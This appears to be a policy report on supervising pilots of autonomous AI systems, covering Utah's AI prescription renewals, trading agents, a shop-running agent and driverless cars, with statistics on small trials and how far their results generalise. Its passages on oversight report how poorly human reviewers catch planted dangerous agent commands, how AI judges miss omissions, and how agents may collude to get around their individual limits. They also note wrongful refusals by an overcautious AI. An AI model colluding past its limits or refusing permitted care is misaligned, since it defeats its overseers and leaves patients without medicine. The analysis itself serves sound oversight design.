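| Doctronic, Utah | Drug list; patients in phases one and two | Doctors, first before and later after each renewal; pharmacists and patients at any time | 250 prescriptions per medication group and the state's approval | Doctronic's doctors; an outside evaluation has begun | The state can demand a plan or end the agreement |
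| Nolla Health, Utah | Short list of topical drugs; patients in early stages | Two doctors before each prescription; later, review afterwards | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Reviewing doctors | Automatic return to full prior review |
| Anthropic's office shops | Budget; access to payment | Staff, before each purchase | Anthropic's own decision | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Staff cancel orders and change the tools |
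| Trading algorithms, EU | Instruments, orders, positions, venues | Software before each order; staff in real time | The firm's own decision | The firm | Staff cancel all open orders |
| DX Terminal Pro | 12 tokens, trade size, the deposit | Software before each trade; owners can pause or sell everything | No later stage | DXRG | Software rejects the trade and the agent tries again |
| ChatGPT payments, India | 10,000 rupees and 90 days per reserve | Users, by withdrawing permission | Central bank approval of the wider standard | The pilot's partners | Liability still unsettled in September 2026 |
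| AI Live Testing, UK | Set separately for each firm | The firm's staff; the FCA can end participation | An FCA panel admits firms; the firm decides on launch | The firm and the FCA | Suspension or removal from the scheme |
| Tests outside a sandbox, EU | Six months, extendable once | Overseers can reverse decisions; participants can withdraw | The authority approves the plan | The company | The company removes the danger, or suspends or ends the test |
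| Driverless cars, California | Roads, areas, conditions; fleet size if the DMV chooses | Remote staff, emergency crews, the DMV | 50,000 miles per testing step, then approval by both agencies | Mostly the company | The DMV limits, suspends or downgrades the permit |

Only Nolla's contract automatically takes authority away from the whole system after a serious failure. Trading firms' execution throttles also act without a human decision, but each stops only one strategy. In most of the other cases, someone has to decide whether a failure is serious enough to act on.

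### What each kind of cap leaves open

A money cap doesn't limit what an agent can promise or demand, as with the $50,000 of store credit and the invoices to strangers.

A cap on patients limits how many people a system can hurt, but not how many prescriptions it writes. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", with many patients returning almost immediately for a second or third drug. If each of the 1,000 patients in phase two renewed three drugs, 3,000 renewals would take effect before a doctor reviewed them.

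Restricting where driverless cars can operate keeps them off roads they can't handle, but it doesn't limit how many can fail at once inside the permitted area, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

A list of permitted actions does the most to limit the harm from a single mistake. But a permitted action can still be wrong for a particular person, or harmful when many agents take it at once, as when agents in DX Terminal Pro rushed to buy one token. Repetition can also cause harm, since a series of renewals that each looked reasonable could lead to the outdated treatment that the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) feared. Doctronic's protocol partly addresses this risk by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician, though it leaves the number to the "accepted standard of care" for each medicine.

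As with the lending model, none of these caps limits the harm from a wrongful refusal, such as a patient running out of blood pressure pills because the AI was too cautious. Tighter caps can make this harm worse.

### Counts, thresholds and judgement

A count, such as 50,000 miles driven, is the easiest gate to check. But a bad system can reach the count as easily as a good one, so the gate guarantees only that the regulator will have some evidence.

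A performance threshold is more useful because a system can fail it. Nolla's threshold may not be very demanding, though. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the company was already claiming more than 96% agreement with clinicians as the pilot began, slightly above the 95% pass mark. A company can also raise its agreement rate by having the AI escalate every difficult case. The state could prevent this by also limiting the escalation rate.

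Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human work a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by just 0.3 percentage points, too little for a gate based on accuracy to separate them. Reaching the same 76% reliability target required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks.

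A regulator's judgement can account for problems that the contract did not anticipate, such as Doctronic's attempt to exclude malpractice liability. It is also harder to predict or challenge. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes each agreement as a test of whether a company can use AI "safely enough" to deserve temporary relief, but Doctronic's signed protocol sets no numerical threshold for "safely enough".

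Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to this whole approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He thinks companies are defining their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and deploying their systems while promising to study performance later. He would prefer something like medical licensing, with common standards that an AI system must meet before it treats patients.

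Common standards would make it much easier to compare companies. But someone has to write the tests, and Bressman himself says that passing a medical-board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark for these models. Supporters of pilots can reply that limited real use is one way to find out what a better test should contain. Even so, a state can set a pass mark before a pilot starts, as Utah did for Nolla. The regulator's judgement would then be more useful for refusing a system that has passed than for excusing one that hasn't.

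### Company figures and outside checks

Companies supply most of the figures in these cases, partly because only they have the logs. An outside check can confirm that a company reported its own figures correctly, or it can measure something the company didn't. Utah's third-party check of Doctronic's data seems to be mainly the first kind. It could catch careless or false reporting, but not harm that Doctronic never recorded. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to report adverse health outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", and a company that doesn't follow up with its patients will learn of very few.

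The reviewers' independence is also easy to overstate. Nolla's agreement calls for two independent doctors, but ASCO AI in Oncology identifies one of the doctors overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, as the company's chief medical advisor. The two reviewers could be independent of each other but not of Nolla.

DX Terminal Pro is unusual because outsiders can use a public ledger to confirm how much its agents traded. They cannot confirm how often the limits stopped the agents, because the prompts, the model's answers and the rejected trades are in DXRG's internal logs, according to Barton and colleagues.

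### What human override needs

Override is useful only if a person notices the problem in time to act. In DX Terminal Pro's largest wave of selling, agents sold one token 438 times, with a median of 9.5 seconds between sales. Owners could pause their own agents, but few would have been watching then.

The person also needs to know what to do. Knight Capital's technicians had full authority over their own servers and still made things worse.

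The cases also differ in what happens while the system waits for an answer. A trading algorithm can usually just stop, but a stopped Waymo car may block a fire engine, and a patient whose prescription renewal sits in a queue may miss several doses. Because stopping can itself cause harm, a pilot's plan should specify how long the system can wait and who takes over if nobody responds.

It helps if some of the people who can override the AI work for someone other than its operator. A pharmacist can send a Doctronic renewal back to a doctor, and may know the patient. The pilot's protocol starts counting these referrals in phase two. It would be better to start in phase one, so that the state could see whether pharmacists were raising problems that the reviewing doctors had missed.

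Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis by Anthropic in which experienced users of its coding agent approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. Watching and interrupting, instead of approving each step, may be a sensible way to supervise work that a person can watch and undo. It fits prescribing badly, because nobody watches the conversation as it happens. More interruptions also don't prove that users caught the mistakes that mattered.

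### How well reviewers catch machine errors

Recent research on reviewers is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers were asked to approve or reject a coding agent's commands. Once in each session, the experiment replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

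Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those lower stakes might explain why they caught so little overall, but they don't easily explain why the testers caught even less later, when the stakes were the same.

Doctors have similar trouble. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

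This collapse came after ten correct suggestions, while a doctor reviewing prescription renewals may see hundreds. Errors were also far more common in the study than they should be in a working product, which probably made them easier to expect.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are hard to check, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Better displays may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

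*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI models that check clinical notes and found that they were especially bad at noticing missing information. Five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. In a study by Biro and colleagues, which the paper cites, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and omissions were no harder for them to spot than false statements. Doctronic's protocol has a language model review every patient conversation. If that model has the same weakness, it will help least with the main worry about renewals, which is information the patient didn't mention.

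These results may not carry over fully to live pilots. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Utah's reviewing doctors questioned some of the renewals the AI recommended, so they weren't approving everything by reflex. A pilot could settle the question by planting errors and publishing how many its reviewers catch, but Utah's published percentages don't include that figure.

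### Reviewing 10,000 decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 50 of them (0.5%) wrong. If people review every decision before it takes effect and catch 90% of the errors, they stop 45. If they instead review a random 10% afterwards, the sample will contain about five errors and they will find four or five, but all 50 will already have taken effect.

A 90% catch rate looks generous given the research. These are the results at lower rates:

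| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors stopped by full prior review | Errors found in a 10% sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 4 or 5 |
| 30%, similar to the doctors checking messages | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 7 | 0 or 1 |

At two minutes per decision, full review takes about 333 hours. That is more than seven hours for each error stopped if reviewers catch 90% of errors, and about 49 hours if they catch 13.6%. If reviewers also wrongly reject 2% of good decisions, 199 people will face a needless delay or refusal, while at most 45 will avoid a mistake. So apart from the company's wish to save money, there is a reasonable case for no longer reviewing every decision in advance.

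The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review then becomes episodic rather than continuous. The example supports that objection if the alternative is a random sample. But reviewers could check the riskiest tenth of decisions before they take effect. If that tenth contained 60% of the errors, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors they see would stop 27 of the 50 errors with a tenth of the work. They would also see an error about once in 33 decisions instead of once in 200, which might help them stay alert. Utah's proposed questions for patients on blood thinners work similarly, because any "yes" sends the case to a doctor. The method fails when the system lacks the fact that makes a case risky, because the case will then look safe.

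Checking decisions afterwards can still prevent harm that builds up slowly. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that doctors will review Nolla's prescriptions daily in the second stage, so they could catch a wrong cream before a patient had used it for weeks. Daily review would not help someone whose agent had already made a bad trade.

### The dispute over agreement rates

Regulators have good reasons to favor agreement rates. Reviewers can measure agreement from the first day of a pilot, though this takes their time. Serious harm from routine refills should be rare and may take months to appear, so waiting for outcomes could take a long time. If patients would otherwise have relied on a doctor's decision, matching that decision is also a reasonable minimum.

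The main objection is that agreement measures how closely the AI matches its reviewers, not what happens to patients. If the AI and the doctor both renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, they agree but the patient is worse off. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, calls agreement a measure of protocol compliance. Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, wants rigorous trials before anyone removes human oversight entirely.

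Careless reviewers also raise the rate of agreement with an AI system. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers never reject a correct decision, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors will report 92% agreement. Those who catch only 20% will report 98%, and the system will seem to have improved.

The agreement rate can also be unfair to a good system, because a disagreement counts against the system even when its answer was better than the reviewer's. Doctronic's application cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

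Doctronic's benchmarks for the three phases cover approvals, agreement, technical success, requests for a human, satisfaction and speed, but not health outcomes. The protocol provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but the agreement lasted only 12 months. The state has since said it plans to measure effects on public health in later phases.

An agreement rate can justify keeping a poor system in phase one, but it is a weak reason to let renewals go out before a doctor has seen them. Before taking that step, Utah could follow up with the phase one patients after 90 days and compare their missed doses, side effects and hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. This would be slower and more expensive than another round of doctors checking the AI's notes, and patients who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't. But it would come closer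 to answering the Medical Licensing Board's question.

### What worked when something went wrong

Some failures did little damage because the agent could not finish what it had started. With the $5 MacBooks, a person had to complete the purchase. The absurd price also helped, because that person might have missed a price that was only 10% too low. Knight's position limit, by contrast, could not block an order.

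Information from outside the company mattered just as much. It came from another government agency in Cruise's case, from school bus cameras in Austin, and from medical and pharmacy board members in Utah. None of these sources depended on the company for evidence or money.

Regulators also did better when they could take back part of a system's authority. California's DMV lacked that power over Cruise in 2023. Once it had the power, it barred Waymo from freeways six days after the cars drove into the closed lanes on Highway 101.

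## How far the results of a small trial can be stretched

Suppose a pilot handles 250 cases and harms nobody. The system may be harmless, but one that seriously harms one person in 1,000 would also get through 250 cases without seriously harming anyone about 78% of the time. How well the result predicts the next 100,000 cases depends on how rare the harm is and how much conditions change after the trial.

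### What zero harms can rule out

Let *p* be the chance that one case ends in harm, and suppose that the cases are independent. The chance that *n* cases in a row all end well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

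*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when reading reports of operations with no complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a run this clean if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
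| 250 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The bound is the rate above which a run with no harm would have been quite surprising. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. To show that a harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a pilot needs about 30,000 cases without that harm, 120 times the number at Utah's 250-case gate.

The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every harmful case. If they recognise only 30% of them, the upper bound on the harm rate after 250 cases with no harm found rises from 1.2% to 4%. Repeat patients also weaken the evidence. If 80 patients account for all 250 renewals and the danger depends mostly on the patient, the effective sample size is closer to 80.

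Road deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very large number of miles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

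A big enough fleet can cover the first of these distances, and Waymo counted 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of 2025. But by the time a company has that much evidence about deaths, its cars are a normal part of traffic. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to draw the same conclusion about injuries.

Estimating an agreement rate takes fewer cases, though the margin of error is still wide with 300. If doctors agree with an AI system in 285 of 300 cases, or 95%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 97%. A regulator who set the pass mark at 95% would pass a system whose true rate is 93% about one time in ten, and fail a system whose true rate is exactly 95% about four times in ten. With 3,000 cases, the margin would shrink to less than one percentage point either way.

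### Severe harm in a trial of six people

On March 13, 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody intended for leukemia and autoimmune diseases. Within minutes, their immune systems began to release large amounts of inflammatory substances. All six needed intensive care. Nobody died, but some suffered permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody research.

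The researchers had set the starting dose at a fraction of the amount that seemed safe in animals. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, explains that the drug may have been much more potent in humans than in monkeys because its target differs slightly between the two. The monkeys had shown a mild version of the same reaction, which should have prompted more caution.

The trial's small size limited the number of victims but not the severity of their injuries. The staff dosed all six men at the same time, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. The European Medicines Agency published new guidelines in 2007 and revised them after a volunteer died in 2016 in a French trial of a different drug. Researchers testing a risky new drug now usually dose one volunteer first and wait before dosing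 the next.

The operator of an AI pilot can stagger exposure in the same way, by starting one agent and watching it before starting more. The wait has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. An hour between volunteers would probably have been enough with TGN1412, but it would do little to catch the slow kidney damage a blood pressure pill can cause.

### Harm that appears only with wider or longer use

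Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, came onto the market in 1999. A trial submitted to the FDA the next year found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* recounts that people at first attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question.

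In a later trial of 2,586 patients, 46 of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The increased risk appeared after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it.

A pilot the size of Utah's first stage would almost certainly have missed this. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the rates were about 3.6% and 2%. With 125 patients in each group, that would mean four or five events against two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. Without a placebo group, doctors would have seen only a few heart attacks among people who were already at some risk of one. The rule of three would not help, because it only works for harms that people can recognise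 in a single case.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) suggests that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure stretches a trial too far in the other direction, because it applies the trial's extra risk of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, many of whom presumably took the drug for much less than 18 months.

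### Early sites are unusual

A large trial can mislead too if it takes place somewhere unusual. The company Opower sent households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to use less. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) checked how well the first ten trials predicted the other 101.

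In the first ten trials, which covered about half a million households, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. In the later trials, the average was 1.26%. Allcott predicted the later results from the first ten, using two methods to adjust for differences between the households, such as income and electric heating. The predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. For a national program, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

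Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to sign up first, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity. An earlier study of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten trials.

In medicine, this kind of selection can be dangerous. Allcott describes two trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation effective, its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that hadn't taken part, and some of their patients might have done better with drugs instead of surgery.

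AI pilots select their participants in similar ways. The FCA's panel chooses firms with mature prototypes, and Doctronic's first patients were people willing to photograph a pill bottle and answer an AI system's questions. Later patients may find this harder or describe their symptoms less clearly. Selection can also make a system look worse than it is, as when Anthropic's employees tried much harder to trick its shop than ordinary customers would.

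Selection also happens when people decide which results to publish. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of "nudges", small changes meant to influence behavior, published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large US nudge units. The journal trials raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the units' trials by 1.4. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. A company that ran five pilots and published only the best one would mislead regulators in the same way.

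### Quality and supervision after the trial

Programs often become less effective as they grow because they run short of suitable staff. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) gives the example of California, which reduced class sizes across the state after an experiment in Tennessee had produced promising results. California needed so many teachers that it hired less experienced ones, and the benefits were much smaller than in Tennessee.

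This problem affects AI systems less directly. The ten-thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first, and a larger service may even cost less per user. But expanding the staff who work around the model is as hard as hiring more teachers. A company can have a handful of doctors it knows well review its first few hundred prescriptions. If it writes 50,000 a month and each review takes two minutes, it needs about ten full-time doctors.

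Supervision also tends to be better during a trial. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017), in *What Can We Learn From Experiments*, point out that patients usually get closer clinical supervision in a study than afterward, so they follow instructions better. Health workers also wash their hands less reliably in ordinary practice. Researchers who run a trial have strong reasons to follow the protocol, but the organisation that takes over may have other priorities.

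Utah plans to reduce doctors' supervision in later phases of its prescribing pilots. Suppose the doctors in phase one stop two thirds of the harmful renewals. If no patient is harmed in 250 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of harm for the AI and the doctors together. Without the doctors, the bound would be three times as high, at 3.6%. The state could measure the risk without doctors directly by having them record what would have happened if they hadn't intervened.

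### More attempts and better attackers

A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in a small test may still give some when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict this. For each prompt, the researchers estimated the probability of a forbidden answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero, instead of only checking whether the prompt had produced one. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of prompts grew, so the researchers could extend the trend to numbers they hadn't tested.

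One study used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but such forecasts are much better than assuming that a problem absent from a small test will stay absent at a larger scale. For example, if each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance.

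The method assumes that later prompts will be like the tested ones and that attackers don't learn from their failures. But attackers do learn, and they work harder when there is more to steal. Suppose a fraud costs $20,000 to develop and earns $50 per victim. A pilot with 200 users could yield at most $10,000, so a criminal seeking profit would not target the pilot. With 100,000 users, the same fraud could earn $5 million.

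The cap that protects a pilot's users also removes much of the reason to attack them, so a pilot without fraud is weak evidence that a full service would be safe from it. The operator can partly make up for this by paying skilled testers to break the system, with a reward based on what a criminal could earn from the full service.

### Agents that interact or fail together

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several dangers that tests of a single agent cannot predict. Agents may work together to get around their individual limits, or pass on private information, and one agent's mistake can spread through the others. Ten agents can form only 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form almost 500,000, so a small pilot will test very few of the combinations possible in a large deployment.

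Agents can also fail together without interacting. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 30 will occur during a 30-day pilot. But if the agents share a model and the same rare event breaks them all, they will all fail together on about 1 day in 1,000, so there is a 97% chance that no failures will occur during the pilot.

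Suppose a pilot records 30,000 agent-days without a failure but covers only 30 independent days. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 10% per day. Its operator could honestly report the 30,000 agent-days and use the same rule to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, but that calculation treats every agent-day as independent. The same caution applies to DX Terminal Pro, whose agents all shared one model and one market.

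Nobody knows yet how common such failures will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence of them so far in deployed systems, but says the risk may grow as systems with several agents become more common. The agents' rush to buy one token in DX Terminal Pro and Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power cut are early warnings.

Experts also disagree about how well operators can control the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another comment was that proper controls on deployed systems could reduce at least one danger, coordinated cyberattacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, treats the conditions that make joint failures more likely as reasons for extra controls, but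 notes that a deployment can have several of them and still work well.

### A new model halfway through

AI companies release new models so often that a year-long pilot may outlast the model it started with. If a company switches models after 200 of 250 clean cases, a regulator could count all 250 and get an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, but this assumes that the new model is at least as safe as the old one. Counting only the new model's 50 cases would raise the bound to about 6% and discard evidence that may still be relevant.

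*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's safety record counts after conditions change. In its example, a car that has driven safely in winter starts driving in summer, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to about 90%, and more winter driving would add little.

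The method deliberately uses the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs. But the car in the example stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. An assessor can use weather and traffic records to judge whether summer is safer, but would find it much harder to be 90% sure that a new language model is no worse at a particular job. The new model may be better on average and still make a mistake the old one never made.

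### What a small trial can still show

Failures are far more informative than clean runs. Suppose a company claims that its system causes serious harm in only 1 case in 10,000. If that were true, the chance of seeing any such harm in 250 cases would be only about 2.5%, so even one would be a good reason to doubt the claim, and two would practically refute it. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives an approximate 95% range for the rate after one event in *N* cases, from 0.1/*N* to 4.7/*N*. For 250 cases, that is 0.04% to 1.9%, well above the company's 0.01%.

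A small trial is also a good way to find common faults, including ones nobody thought to look for. A fault that affects 1 case in 100 has a 92% chance of occurring at least once in 250 cases, but one that affects 1 in 1,000 has only a 22% chance.

Even a trial with no failures can be valuable when people already know something about the system. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the model then completes 250 flights safely, the chance that it is the riskier kind falls from 10% to 0.9%, and the risk on the next flight falls to about 1 in 11,000.

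The improvement is this large because the bad airliners would probably have crashed within 250 flights. If their chance of an accident were 1 in 10,000 per flight, 250 safe flights would hardly change anyone's opinion. So a small trial can be reassuring when a system is either very good or terrible, but it can't distinguish a very good system from one that is slightly too dangerous.

Supporters of small trials can also object to treating the upper bound as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen for caution can backfire when people base later decisions on them. For example, a state that assumed 1.2% of patients would be harmed might reject a service whose real rate was far lower, leaving people without their medicine. The paper recommends using everything already known about the risk. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational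 Testing* (2020) takes a similar view of self-driving cars, showing that limited prior knowledge combined with road testing can support useful but cautious claims.

But much of this prior knowledge comes from the company. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where even costly official assessments were badly wrong. A regulator should therefore give more weight to prior evidence that outsiders have produced or can check.

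### How to make the results travel further

Random assignment would help most with harms like rofecoxib's. If more patients want an AI service than a pilot can take, the operator can choose among them by lottery and follow both those who get the service and those who don't. Where agents affect one another, assigning whole towns or markets would be better, because an agent in one group could otherwise change the results in the other. Such spillovers have also complicated stock-market pilots.

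Using varied sites makes a trial's result less likely to depend on one favorable setting. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues mention a reading program that showed promise at first but had no discernible effect when researchers repeated it in five districts in Oklahoma and Texas. A regulator could let a company choose its first site but require that the next few be chosen at random from all those that might eventually use the system. At least one site should have the staffing the company plans to use after the expansion.

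The operator should also decide in advance when the trial will stop. If a company can keep testing 300 new cases at a time until it reaches 95% agreement, a system whose true agreement rate is 93% has about a 40% chance of passing within five attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or count all the results together.

A stricter stopping rule for harm catches more unsafe systems but also stops more acceptable ones. Suppose a pilot of 250 cases must stop at the second serious harm. It would have about a 71% chance of stopping a system that causes serious harm in 1 in 100 cases, and a less than 3% chance of wrongly stopping one that does so in 1 in 1,000. Stopping at the first harm would raise those chances to 92% and 22%. For severe harm, it may be best to pause at the first case and investigate before deciding whether to end the trial.

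The size of each expansion should depend on the evidence so far. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a rollout that keeps risk acceptable while safe operation provides evidence for the next step. The rule of three gives a rough way to size each step. After *n* clean cases, the upper bound on the expected number of harms in the next *m* cases is about 3 × *m*/*n*. If a pilot went from 250 clean cases to another 100,000, the bound would be 1,200 harms. If each stage is no larger than all the clean cases before it, the bound never exceeds three. Doubling the total seven times from 250 would bring it to 32,000, enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 if every case was clean and nothing important had changed.

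Monitoring has to continue after the expansion, and it can't depend only on people reporting problems. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that reporting systems miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions. The operator of an AI prescribing service could instead keep comparing its patients' health with that of similar patients outside the service. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues would prefer a full-scale experiment, which the operator could run by introducing the service in different regions at randomly chosen times.

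When the model changes, the operator needs a new test. It can first run the new model on past cases and have reviewers examine every decision that differs from the old model's. This is cheap and may reveal new mistakes, but it can't show how users will respond. The operator should therefore next give the new model to a small group of users, with the same supervision the old model had at the start, while everyone else stays on the old one.

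## How pilot results have changed rules

In 2005 the SEC began a pilot that suspended a 67-year-old restriction on short selling for about 1,000 US stocks and kept it for about 2,000 others. It repealed the restriction for every stock in 2007 and adopted a new one in 2010. The pilot didn't involve AI, but few regulators have tested a national rule so carefully before changing it.

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. The tick test was a restriction meant to stop short sellers from driving a falling price down further. If a stock trades at $47.00 and then at $47.04, a short seller may sell at $47.04 because the price has just risen. If the next trade is at $47.00, the short seller has to wait for a buyer willing to pay more than that.

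By 2004 the SEC had granted many exemptions from the tick test, and stocks on other markets had a different test or none. The SEC wanted to know whether the restriction still had any benefit.

### How the SEC chose the stocks

The SEC started with the Russell 3000 index, which covers about 98% of the US stock market by value. It sorted the companies by exchange and then by trading volume, and suspended the restriction for every third company, starting with the second. This worked much like random assignment. No company could choose its group, and the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007) reports that the two groups were statistically similar beforehand. Most AI pilots rely on volunteers and have no similar group to compare them with.

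The pilot began on May 2, 2005. SEC economists compared the four months before that date with the six months after it for each group. Short selling made up a larger share of trading in the pilot stocks, so the restriction had been limiting it. Average daily volatility didn't change significantly, although prices became more volatile for smaller companies and less volatile for larger ones.

The economists also looked for "bear raids", in which short sellers push a price down to frighten other investors into selling. A raid should cause a sharp fall that soon reverses. Quick reversals became somewhat more common in the pilot stocks, but upward spikes increased as much as downward ones, which doesn't fit a wave of raids.

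Outsiders could check this work because nine markets published data on each short sale. Four academic teams sent the SEC their own studies of the pilot. At a public meeting, nine of the 12 outside experts explicitly supported removing the restriction and the other three gave no direct opinion, according to the SEC (2006). The SEC repealed the restriction in July 2007.

### What the pilot had not tested

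The New York Stock Exchange supported the repeal but pointed out that the market hadn't fallen sharply during the pilot, so nobody knew how unrestricted short selling would affect a crash. It wanted exchanges to be able to bring restrictions back in an emergency. One trader suggested an automatic restriction after a 10% fall. The American Stock Exchange asked for more research on small companies, many of which it listed.

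The SEC rejected all three ideas, mainly because it wanted one simple rule for every market. It also had some evidence about falling markets from outside the pilot. The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) cites a study of falling Nasdaq prices in 2000 and 2001, which found no significant difference in short selling between stocks with and without a price restriction. The SEC noted that it could still impose restrictions in an emergency.

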